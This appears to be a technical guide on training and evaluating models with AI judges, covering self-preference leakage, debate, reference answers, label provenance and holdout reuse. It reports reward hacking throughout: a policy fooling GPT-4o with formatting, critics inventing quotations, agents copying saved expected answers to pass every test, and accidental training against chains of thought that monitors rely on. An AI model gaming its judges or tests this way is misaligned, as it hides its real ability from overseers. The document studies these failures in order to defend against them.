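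GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and copies of a small model, the students, were fine-tuned on each set of answers. Each of the three large models then compared the students. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student only 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above average. The leakage score is the mean of these two excesses, or 20%.

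With a Mistral student and the GPT-4o and Gemini families, the scores were:

| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect depended heavily on which models were involved. Between GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero.

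Leakage was also much smaller when the student learned from the large model's preferences through DPO (a score of 5.2%) than when it was fine-tuned on the large model's answers (23.6%). A developer who uses a judge only to choose between other models' responses is therefore less exposed to leakage than one who also trains on the judge's own writing. The risk is greater for a developer who follows the earlier suggestion to train on a strong model's answers rather than its verdicts, and then uses the same model to score the result.

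Telling a judge to be fair is unlikely to help. The judges recognised their own student models' writing no better than chance, although a small classifier could tell which student had written an answer 82% of the time. On a separate set of human-labelled comparisons, prompt instructions did not reduce the bias, but a correction based on held-out examples cut Li and colleagues' measure of it from 17.8 to 7.3.

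One weakness of the leakage score is that it compares judges only with each other. GPT-4o and Gemini may legitimately reward different qualities, and each student may have learned the qualities its teacher rewards. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for one GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. This suggests that about half of the score came from style, but it doesn't show whether the rest was bias.

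### When the training judge also scores the test

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a clear case that Jinyan Su found by accident while comparing 16 training runs for another project. A Qwen3-4B model learned to answer questions from the HotpotQA dataset, and GPT-4o supplied the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one. The test used different factual questions, from SimpleQA, that the model never saw in training, but GPT-4o scored those answers too, again with the correct answers in its prompt.

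For about 400 steps, the model scored around 5% on the test. Its score then jumped to about 95%. By the end of training it had fallen to 31.3% on a fixed sample of 150 questions, and Su does not explain the drop.

A text search found the correct answer, or its main words, in 6.7% of the trained model's 150 responses. Of the responses that GPT-4o had marked correct, 85% had no match. The search could miss correct answers that were worded differently, but it found slightly more matches in the untrained model's responses, 8.0%, even though GPT-4o had marked only 5.3% of those responses correct. The trained model had learned to write longer answers with headings, bullet points and invented sections of "key context", but it had not learned more facts.

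New test questions did not help, because the judge accepted the same style on both datasets. Repeating the evaluation would not have revealed the problem either. When Su ran GPT-4o five more times on the same responses, the score stayed between 32% and 34%.

Su also asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing their content. Their score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%, or to 20.0% when a newer model did the rewriting. These increases are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that can produce the right answer might add it while rewriting, and Su did not report a text search of the rewritten answers.

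Su later switched to a judge with a five-line prompt that asks only whether the two answers mean the same thing, and has seen no hacking since. But the new judge still scores both training and testing. Su noticed the first failure because the score jumped suddenly, and a slower rise from the same cause could easily be mistaken for learning.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also took its rewards and test scores from language models, but its three authors checked the test judge against their own ratings. They rated 150 responses for harm without knowing the model, the training step or the judge's score. The judge agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.786 against 0.807 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was more lenient than they were on some kinds of response, so they relied on it to track changes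 during training but not for absolute scores.

### The dispute over relevance judgments

Researchers who study search engines have argued about the same problem. At TREC, a long-running series of evaluations, teams submit search systems and human assessors decide which retrieved passages are relevant. In 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues compared the assessors' judgments with those of Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to grade each passage. They ranked 75 systems by each set of judgments, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.89. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that Umbrela's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments".

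Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Much of the high correlation came from weak systems that any method could tell apart from the good ones. Among the top 15 systems, tau was only 0.56. Clarke's team had also submitted a system designed to exploit automatic assessment by ordering its results with a language model's relevance judgments. It ranked 5th under Umbrela's assessments but 28th under human ones.

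Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team used Umbrela to reorder its results. The systems improved according to human judgments, so Umbrela was useful as part of a search engine, but it was no longer useful for evaluating the systems. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where Umbrela and the assessors ranked seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. Umbrela gave twelve systems scores above 0.95 out of 1, while their scores from human judgments were between 0.68 and 0.72.

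The simulation is an extreme case, because the systems used exactly the same labels they were later scored with. Human assessors had also judged only 27 queries, so the order of the top five is uncertain, but the drop in scores from above 0.95 to about 0.70 is too large and consistent to be chance. Upadhyay and colleagues had shown that Umbrela could rank systems built without it, and their result doesn't carry over to systems that use it. Similarly, when a developer validates a judge on existing models, that validation doesn't carry over to a new model trained with the judge.

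Clarke and Dietz go further, arguing that only people can supply a gold standard for relevance because search engines exist to serve people. This argument is persuasive for judging usefulness to a human reader, but it wouldn't apply to questions such as whether a program passes its tests.

### Judges that train other judges

A new judge trained on an earlier judge's verdicts can learn the earlier judge's errors. If the first judge prefers long answers, the second will probably learn to prefer them too, and frequent agreement between them is then no evidence that either is right.

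The process can still produce a better judge. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge of text and images that learned from its own filtered verdicts over four rounds. Its average score on two outside benchmarks rose by 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later one. Developers need such outside tests because a judge that had only become more confident in its mistakes would also agree with itself more often.

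If the judge and the policy are the same model, training the policy also changes the judge, so a rising pass rate may come from better answers or from a more lenient judge. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a check for this on pairs of arguments that people had rated. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and kept the 6,433 pairs on which the order did not change its verdict, either before or after training. The trained judge chose the argument that people preferred about as often as before, so training had neither reduced nor improved its accuracy on those pairs.

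### When self-judging has worked

Self-judging works best on tasks where an answer is much easier to check than to find. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 takes some searching, but 7 × 3 − 2 = 19 is quick to check. Qwen 2.5 7B improved by about 20% when it learned from its own verdicts, as much as when a program checked the answers.

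The researchers used a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, so it couldn't become more lenient during training, and showed it only the final answer, without any explanation that might sway it. Even so, the policy learned to exploit three of the four judge prompts they tried. They used a program that checked the answers to find the prompt that wasn't exploited. Without such a check, someone might have chosen one of the other three.

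The same model also wrote, solved and judged its own integration problems. Its score on a university integration contest rose to 43%, which Simonds and colleagues report as an 8% improvement, then levelled off. They attribute the plateau to the frozen judge. In another run, GPT-4o judged a stronger Qwen model, whose score rose from 50% to 67% although GPT-4o scored only 42%. A judge evidently doesn't have to be better at a task than the model being trained. The contest had only 20 problems, so small differences in these scores mean little, but the team marked the final answers by hand.

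A policy can also reward itself by majority vote. It answers each question many times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that this at first worked about as well as training on correct answers, and at its peak roughly doubled the base model's performance. With longer training, performance could collapse, and *Co-RL* (2026) reports a similar collapse. A policy can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is correct, so a high reward is no longer evidence of learning. A small validation set with correct answers was enough to show when to stop training.

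Correct answers can also improve the judge before it is used. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model criticised solutions while it could see the reference solution, then learned to give the same criticism without it. Training with this judge's feedback improved the policy beyond where ordinary training on checkable answers had levelled off, mainly in mathematics.

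The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that reported improvements from rewarding a model's own confidence may partly reflect test questions that leaked into its earlier training data. A developer can reduce that risk by testing on questions written after the model's training data was collected.

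## Giving the judge better grounds for its verdict

A judge that shares the policy's mistakes can still reach a correct verdict if something outside both models exposes the mistake. Extra reasoning doesn't do this, since a policy in the Meta and Yale experiment learned to deceive judges that reasoned before scoring. A program or a correct answer adds the most outside information because it settles what the result should be. The documents and instructions behind an answer give the facts and requirements it has to fit, but the judge still has to check the answer against them. A critic that argues against the answer brings no new facts, though it may point out a mistake the judge would miss.

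### Correct answers to compare with

A developer doesn't need a judge if a program can check everything that matters about a result, but often a program can check only part of it. If the task is to summarise an article in under 200 words, a program can count the words, and the judge only has to check whether the summary is accurate.

When correct answers vary too much in wording for a program to check, a judge can compare the output with a reference answer. In an early prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the judge to make that comparison first, then identify and correct any mistakes, and finally give a rating from 1 to 10. But the reference answers for MT-Bench, their benchmark, were written by GPT-4. In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues checked the references for its 40 maths and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

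They corrected these references by hand and added 160 new questions on business and finance. Financial professionals wrote the new questions and answers, spending about an hour on each pair. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human verdicts on whether it was correct. The researchers dropped the 14% of answers on which the annotators reached no clear verdict.

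Five of the models then acted as judges, with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, when picking the correct answer from a pair.

| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
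| Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o was a good judge only of questions it could answer, and the other four judges showed the same pattern. GPT-4o's own answer helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and making a judge commit to an answer first has the same limit. With a human reference, GPT-4o graded the questions it couldn't answer almost as well as the ones it could.

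A good reference can matter more than a strong judge. When grading answers one at a time with human references, the small Qwen 2.5 7B had a kappa of 0.54 on the questions it could answer and 0.56 on the rest. With its own references, GPT-4o had 0.52 on the questions it could answer and 0.13 on the rest. These figures cover different questions, because each model got different ones right. But Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen with human references could beat GPT-4o without them on the same set of responses.

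The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had edited to be wrong. A developer can therefore have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them. The drafts should probably come from a model other than the judge, because judges that used their own answers as references favoured their own outputs more.

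The annotators also saw the human references, so part of their agreement with the judges may come from relying on the same text. The judges are old models too, and a current one could answer more of these questions without a reference. It would still need references for questions beyond its ability.

### References for open-ended tasks

A reference answer can mislead the judge when many answers would be acceptable. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find factual errors in news summaries. When the model had the original article, it found 84% of the sentences with errors and wrongly flagged 31% of the correct ones. When it also had a correct human-written summary, it found 93% of the sentences with errors but wrongly flagged 70% of the correct ones.

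They think the judge compared the two summaries, which is easier than searching the article, and treated any fact missing from the human summary as unsupported. On questions with a single correct answer, giving the judge the reference answer along with the source material improved its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) by about 5 points.

*RAVEL* (2026) reports the opposite result on open-ended writing, where references helped. Its judge scored pairs of texts, and on one task its scores matched human preferences 92% of the time. Agreement fell to 72% without the rubric and to 56% without the reference. The two results are compatible if a good example helps a judge rank overall quality but is poor evidence of whether a particular sentence is true.

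### The material behind the answer

Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, varied what a judge could see on seven public benchmarks, including the news summaries. In an example from another benchmark, someone asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to give a figure. A judge that saw only this reply flagged no errors in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it identified a range of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

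Giving the judge the source documents improved its accuracy much more than using a more expensive model. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. Without the documents, the three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. With the documents, it was between 0.775 and 0.795.

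Showing the judge the document raises its Youden's J from 0.13–0.17 to 0.55–0.59. If the judge's errors were random, this would at least triple the learning signal a policy gets from its verdicts.

The relevance of the judge's source material matters more than its length. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source, but made slightly more false complaints (3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36). When they gave it the whole source with numbered sentences and required it to cite one for each complaint, the figure fell to 2.88. In a separate test, giving the judge a document from a different question was worse than giving it none, and raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

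A small program can sometimes do the comparison instead. The team built one around an entailment model, which only estimates whether one statement follows from another, and used it to link each claim in an answer to evidence in the source. It found 92.7% of the errors, compared with 91.5% for Gemini with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. But it could not handle paraphrase, and on a set of summaries it flagged 92% of the correct ones as wrong. It therefore works best on answers that stay close to the wording of their sources.

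In several of these tests, a language model decided whether a judge's complaint matched an error that people had marked. Under a stricter matching rule, seeing the source no longer helped the judge find more errors. The results on the 1,100 claims don't have this weakness, because the team compared each verdict directly with a human label.

### Revisions that made answers worse

Developers also use judges' comments to revise answers, and the revised answers may become training data. Kumar and colleagues tested this process with a judge that lacked the relevant material. Gemini 2.5 Flash commented on an answer, the model that wrote the answer revised it, and an automatic check that used no judge scored the revision.

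The main test used IFEval, a set of instructions with constraints that a program can check, such as length or required keywords. The uninformed judge saw the response but not the instruction. On arithmetic problems, it saw the solution but not the problem, and on factual questions, it saw the question and answer but not the source material.

| | Constraints met | Factual answers correct | Arithmetic solutions correct |
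|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After comments from the uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After comments from the informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| After an instruction to revise, with no comments | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After an error report from the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's comments led the models to fix 90 constraints and break 331. With no comments, they fixed 98 and broke 56. In 185 of the 331 cases, the judge had complained about a constraint that the response already met. The other 146 constraints broke as a side effect of changes made for other reasons. On a sample of 300 responses, the share of constraints met kept falling with further rounds, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

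A judge that can't see the instruction at all is an extreme case. More often, a judge sees the user's request but not the operator's rules in the system prompt. To imitate this, the team removed only the constraints from the request, and the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points.

The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. Arithmetic performance fell after the uninformed judge's comments, but the drop could be due to chance. On factual questions, answers got worse by about the same amount when the model revised without comments, so revising itself may explain most of the loss.

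A judge can also have good material and still write poor comments. The informed Gemini judge barely helped on factual questions and slightly lowered the arithmetic score. Claude Haiku 4.5, given the same information, raised scores on all three tasks, by 7, 16 and 6 points.

These experiments revised answers without training a model on them. Constitutional AI did fine-tune its model on revisions, without first checking each one, and a developer who did the same here would be training on answers that revision had broken. It is safer to show the judge the system prompt, constraints and retrieved passages that the policy saw, and to compare a sample of revisions with the originals before training.

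### An opponent who criticises the answer

For some tasks there is no reference answer, and the judge is too weak to find a mistake even when given all the material. A stronger model might find the mistake and explain it to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a policy this way.

The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The tasks were competition mathematics problems with known answers. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

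1. The policy writes a solution. The judge sees the solution but not the private reasoning that led to it.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as a critic. It reads the solution and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. If r is the share of votes in favour of the solution, the solution earns a reward of r and the criticism earns 1 − r. With six votes out of eight, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
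5. Training uses both rewards to update the one model.

A wrong solution now has to survive criticism, so the policy should gain less from one that only looks right. But the critic also earns more when it persuades the judge to reject a correct solution. After training, the developer discards the critic and uses only the model's first response.

The team compared debate with two other runs, one in which the judge read only the solution and one in which a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the two runs with a judge, the team used the gold labels to measure accuracy but never to set the reward.

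| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Program with the correct answers | 77.3% |

The paper describes this as recovering 45% of the performance gap. The gap is the difference between training on the judge alone and training on correct answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The gain is only about 2 points, and the share of the gap that debate recovered is uncertain. The 77.3% comes from a single training run. If the true figure were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about 66% of the gap. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak, but describes this as an overestimate because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

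After the peak, the reward with the judge alone kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the gold labels. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the verdicts remained reliable for much longer. A developer without gold labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so holding the gains matters more than briefly reaching a similar level.

The outputs explain some of the difference. The policy trained with the judge alone learned to add commentary in which it impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such commentary. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy trained with debate did not learn to impersonate the judge or a critic, but it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem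 flawed.

Letting the policy reply to the criticism before the judge voted made no difference with the normal judge, but it helped the policy when the judge was weaker. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could rarely solve a problem itself. With the reply added, the policy's accuracy came close to that achieved with the normal judge and a single criticism.

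Simpler changes did not work. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose between two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. Early runs with a critic that was not trained alongside the policy did no better than runs with the judge alone, and some did worse.

### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs with no limit on length, its criticisms grew much longer and it won on almost every problem. The team's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, and the main results all depend on them. But a short criticism may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake.

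Even with the limits, the critic used bold text and capitals, and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Against the weakened judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Its standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because confirming one earned it no reward if the judge agreed.

A critic that can spot a mistake may still fail to convince the judge. In a further test, the team used gold labels to train a critic on solutions from a frozen model. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well. When the team instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge tended to stick to its initial verdict.

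A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026) found that solutions became more accurate during training, but this kind of exploitation got worse as the critic learned to win with spurious objections. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes the study as similar in design, with a weaker judge, mathematics problems and the same kinds of comparison run.

The DeepMind team thinks the results differed because the models started with different abilities. Wells and colleagues used a Qwen3 model that could already solve most of the problems in their easier dataset, and the judge was already good at assessing the solutions. The DeepMind team believes this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which left it something to learn. In the DeepMind experiment, the model still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions.

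This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differed in their models and in how much of each model they trained. Their findings are closer than they first seem, since in both studies accuracy rose with debate and critics exploited the judge. DeepMind controlled this exploitation with a word limit. A developer who tries debate should therefore expect the critic to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and should measure how often the judge rejects correct answers and how often it approves wrong ones.

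It is also unclear whether debate works outside mathematics. A critic of a proof can point to a line that doesn't follow, and the judge can check that line. On a question of taste or policy, the judge may have no way to tell a sound objection from one that is merely persuasive. For tasks without known answers, the DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful model, kept out of training, in place of the gold labels. But that model can be deceived too, as the gold-standard model was in the Meta and Yale experiment.

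## Keeping evaluation evidence apart from training labels

Reference answers, source documents and critics can make a judge's approvals more reliable, but every approval is still a proxy label. Approvals are easy to mistake for gold labels later, because a training file may store both as "correct". If a developer mixes 300 human labels with 10,000 approvals and loses track of which are which, they can no longer use the human labels to measure the judge or the policy.

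### A record for every label

To prevent this, the developer stores with each label what produced it and what that person, program or judge had to go on. Here is an invented record for the answer f(2) = 36, which a judge wrongly approved:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 |
| Answer | 36, written by the policy at training step 400 |
| Label | Correct |
| Produced by | Judge |
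| Judge version | "Judge-small", release of 3 August 2026, temperature 0 |
| Prompt and parser | Grading prompt 7, parser 2 (full text of both saved) |
| Shown to the judge | Question and answer, no reference answer |
| Judge's full reply | Saved |
| Independent check | None |
| Status | Proxy: training only |

Suppose a script later computes that f(2) is 0. The developer adds that result, changes the label to "wrong" and the status to gold, and keeps the judge's verdict alongside the new label. Overwriting the verdict would lose evidence of the judge's false-approval rate if the judge had approved the item. The developer should also record why the item was checked, because only checks on randomly chosen items give an unbiased error rate.

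If the judge turns out to be unreliable without a reference answer, for example, the developer can use the other fields to find every verdict it gave without one and run those again.

Human labels need records too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes months of running systems in which one model rewrites another's prompt to raise its score. These systems select changes by score, as training does, though they don't change a model's weights. In one of them, the gold labels came from people who reviewed contract clauses. The program that imported their decisions marked a clause as compliant whenever it didn't find a certain string, even if the reviewer had described a violation. An agent that correctly flagged missing tax clauses therefore lost marks, and the optimising model deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. Comparing the reviewers' saved comments with the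 imported labels could have revealed the error.

### When an approval becomes gold

A judge-approved item becomes gold only through an independent check, and more approvals of the same kind are not enough. The check can be a calculation, a set of tests, or a label from a qualified person who has not seen the judge's verdict.

Collecting more approvals isn't enough, because the judges may make the same errors. If five judges like the one in the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.9, false-approval rate 0.3) made independent errors, five approvals would raise the chance that the weak model's answer is correct from 20% to 98%. If four of them always repeated the first one's verdict, five approvals would raise it only to 43%, the same as one approval. Real panels fall between these two cases, and a developer needs gold labels to measure how much a panel's extra approvals add.

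A judge that has done well against gold labels can produce better proxy labels, with a known error rate, but they are still proxies. So are the unchecked approvals in a batch that passes an audit. If people check 300 of 10,000 approvals and find no mistakes, those 300 are gold labels and the other 9,700 are proxies that are probably right.

Wahi's code-quality benchmark breaks this rule. Senior engineers scored the code in only 15 of the 54 test directories, using a five-point scale and settling their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of theirs on average, and used it to label the rest. Wahi discloses this at length, calls it an example of the problem the paper describes, and explains that the alternative was no benchmark.

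The 0.3 figure comes from the directories used for tuning, so it may understate the model's error on the other 39. In another result from the paper, a judge tuned on a subset of 15 directories matched the reference scores exactly on 80% of them but on only 51.9% of the full set, which implies about 41% on the other 39. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. But if that subset was the one the engineers scored, a model produced the rest of the labels, and some of the drop may be disagreement between that model and the judge.

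### What unpromoted approvals are good for

A developer can use proxy labels to rank candidate answers or to filter a training file. Filtering can be worthwhile even when most of the approved answers are still wrong, as they were with the weak model.

Verdicts can also help people choose which items to review. Items on which two judges disagree, or to which one judge gives a probability near 50%, are worth checking for mistakes. But they are a poor basis for estimating how common mistakes are, and they leave out wrong answers that both judges confidently approve. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on items chosen at random.

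In weighted training, a proxy label counts for less than a gold one. Suppose a file contains 300 gold answers and 10,000 approved answers from the weak model, and each approved answer has a 0.43 chance of being correct. If the developer multiplies the loss on each approved answer by 0.43, the gold answers' share of the total weight rises from 2.9% to 6.5%. Wrong answers still make up 57% of the weight on the approved ones, because every approved answer gets the same weight. Weights help more when they differ between groups. If 90% of audited approvals are right in algebra and 40% in geometry, the developer can give the algebra answers more weight.

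### Separate data and separate judges

A careful developer keeps four sets of data apart.

| Set | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | Gold or proxy | Changing the policy |
| Calibration set | Gold labels and verdicts | Measuring the judge |
| Running audits | Gold | Deciding when to stop and which checkpoint to keep |
| Final audit set | Gold | Supporting the published result |

The data should be split by question or source document, so that all answers to one question, or all clauses from one contract, stay in the same set. An audit item can move to the training set once the audit no longer needs it, which recovers some of the effort spent on it, but a training item can never move to the audit set.

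Agents that can read files need a stricter barrier. In Wahi's early runs, agents found saved results from previous evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a suite of contract questions. With no tools and a clean workspace, the same system passed 68.1%.

A faulty test case exposed the cheating. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation, which an agent doing the analysis honestly would not do, yet the agents passed it. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This is easy to do, but it would miss an agent that copied most answers and failed the impossible case on purpose.

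Separating the data is not enough if the same judge scores both the training and held-out cases. Wahi's strongest claim of real improvement comes from 100 contract-editing cases, 81 for training and 19 held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-out cases. But 10.5 points is only two cases out of 19, and a language model judged both groups. A prompt optimized only for the judge's approval would also have improved on both.

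The test judge should therefore be a different model from the training judge, preferably from another family. Even then, it may accept the same misleading answers, as the gold-standard model did in the Meta and Yale experiment. Any headline claim about accuracy must rest on gold labels, either by counting correct answers directly or by correcting the judge's pass rate with a calibration set from the same policy. In the GSM8K experiment, only a program outside the training loop showed that accuracy had not risen with the pass rate. Without gold labels, a developer can report only that a named judge approved a certain share of the answers.

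### Checks that a judge cannot overrule

Wahi's main proposal is to limit the judge to an advisory role. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change to the prompt, and a third judges the draft, but none of them can apply it. A coordinating agent does that after running fixed checks, such as whether the new prompt still produces output in the required format. If a check fails, the agent rejects the change even if the judge approves it. If the change passes and the judge approves, the agent applies it, reruns the training cases and reverses the change if the pass rate has fallen.

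An early prototype shows why such checks are useful. A model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, so the judge returned text with no ratings in it. The scoring code silently entered 3 out of 5 for each missing rating. The constant 3 had a lower average error against the human scores than the original ratings (0.92 versus 0.96), so the system selected the broken prompt.

Over about 50 rounds, the system blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these had passed the fixed checks and been approved by the judge, but they lowered the pass rate when the agent reran the cases, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. The judge had read the proposed text but could not predict how it would work in practice.

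The system is less deterministic than it sounds, because a judge still decides whether many of the cases pass. In one suite, the optimising model filled its explanations with vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding defects. A rule that accepts any change unless it lowers the pass rate would accept this one. The paper is also one author's account of private systems. It uses one family of models, and each figure comes from a single run. It is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how common they are.

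### Keeping a check out of the reward

Some checks need protection from the training judge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model continues. OpenAI describes these guidelines as initial. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they say automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI wants monitors to be able to read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Once a check affects the reward, a policy can learn to pass it without having the quality it tests for, so a pass becomes weaker evidence.

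Companies have found this separation hard to maintain. OpenAI discloses in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it accidentally graded chains of thought in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, despite its policy against doing so. It found no clear evidence that the reasoning became less informative to monitors, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

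Anthropic made a similar mistake when training Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time.

OpenAI found its own lapses with an automated system. The label record makes such a search possible because it lists what the judge saw for every verdict. A developer can also test whether the check still works. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the company was evaluating how reliably monitors could detect unsafe behaviour, both during training and before deployment.

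### Choosing a checkpoint on the test set

A test set can influence a model without entering the training file. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and tests each on 200 gold-labelled questions. The standard error of each score is about 3.5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 66% on average. A developer who keeps that checkpoint and reports its score overstates its accuracy by about six points. With 2,000 questions, the overstatement would be about two points. Checkpoints from one run make similar mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but using the same questions to choose prompts, judges and reward weights adds to it.

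Wahi's tests of judge prompts have this weakness. Wahi compared six versions of a prompt on the same 54 directories. The first matched 25 of the reference scores and the best matched 28, but chance and selection could explain a gain that small. The best version asked for the reasoning before the score. This may well be a real improvement, but confirming it would require directories that weren't used to choose the prompt.

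Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *The Reusable Holdout* that standard statistical methods assume an analyst chooses the analysis before seeing the data, but in practice each result suggests the next thing to try. For example, a developer tests a model, changes something because of the score, and tests it again on the same questions. Each score reveals a little about those questions, and over many rounds the model can come to fit their quirks. The developer is then, in effect, using the test set as training data, with their own choices in place of the training algorithm.

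How quickly this happens depends on the size of the set. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of analyses that a set of n items can support grows exponentially with n if the analyst plans them all in advance, but only in proportion to n if each analysis depends on earlier results.

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm called Thresholdout to make a test set last longer. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) describes its two ideas, which work as follows:

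1. The algorithm computes a model's score on both the training set and the test set, without showing the test score to the developer.
2. If the two are close, it returns the training score. The developer learns that there is no sign of overfitting, and almost nothing else about the test set.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with a little random noise added, so that the developer can't learn the exact result on these questions.

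The companion paper *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that this avoids overfitting across many analyses. The number of analyses it supports grows with n², which is much better than n but still finite.

Thresholdout is not well suited to training on verdicts. It compares a training score with a test score, which should agree unless the model has overfitted. When the training score comes from a judge and the test score from gold labels, the judge's errors also make the scores differ, so the algorithm would keep releasing information about the test set. It is simpler to make all choices with the running audits and use the final audit set once, after the last choice. If a disappointing result leads the developer to change the model, the next claim needs new questions.

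### Auditing the approvals

Before training on a file of approvals, a developer can estimate an upper limit on how many are wrong by drawing 300 at random and having them checked against the gold standard. Mixing in some rejected answers helps, because the checkers then can't assume that the judge approved everything they see.

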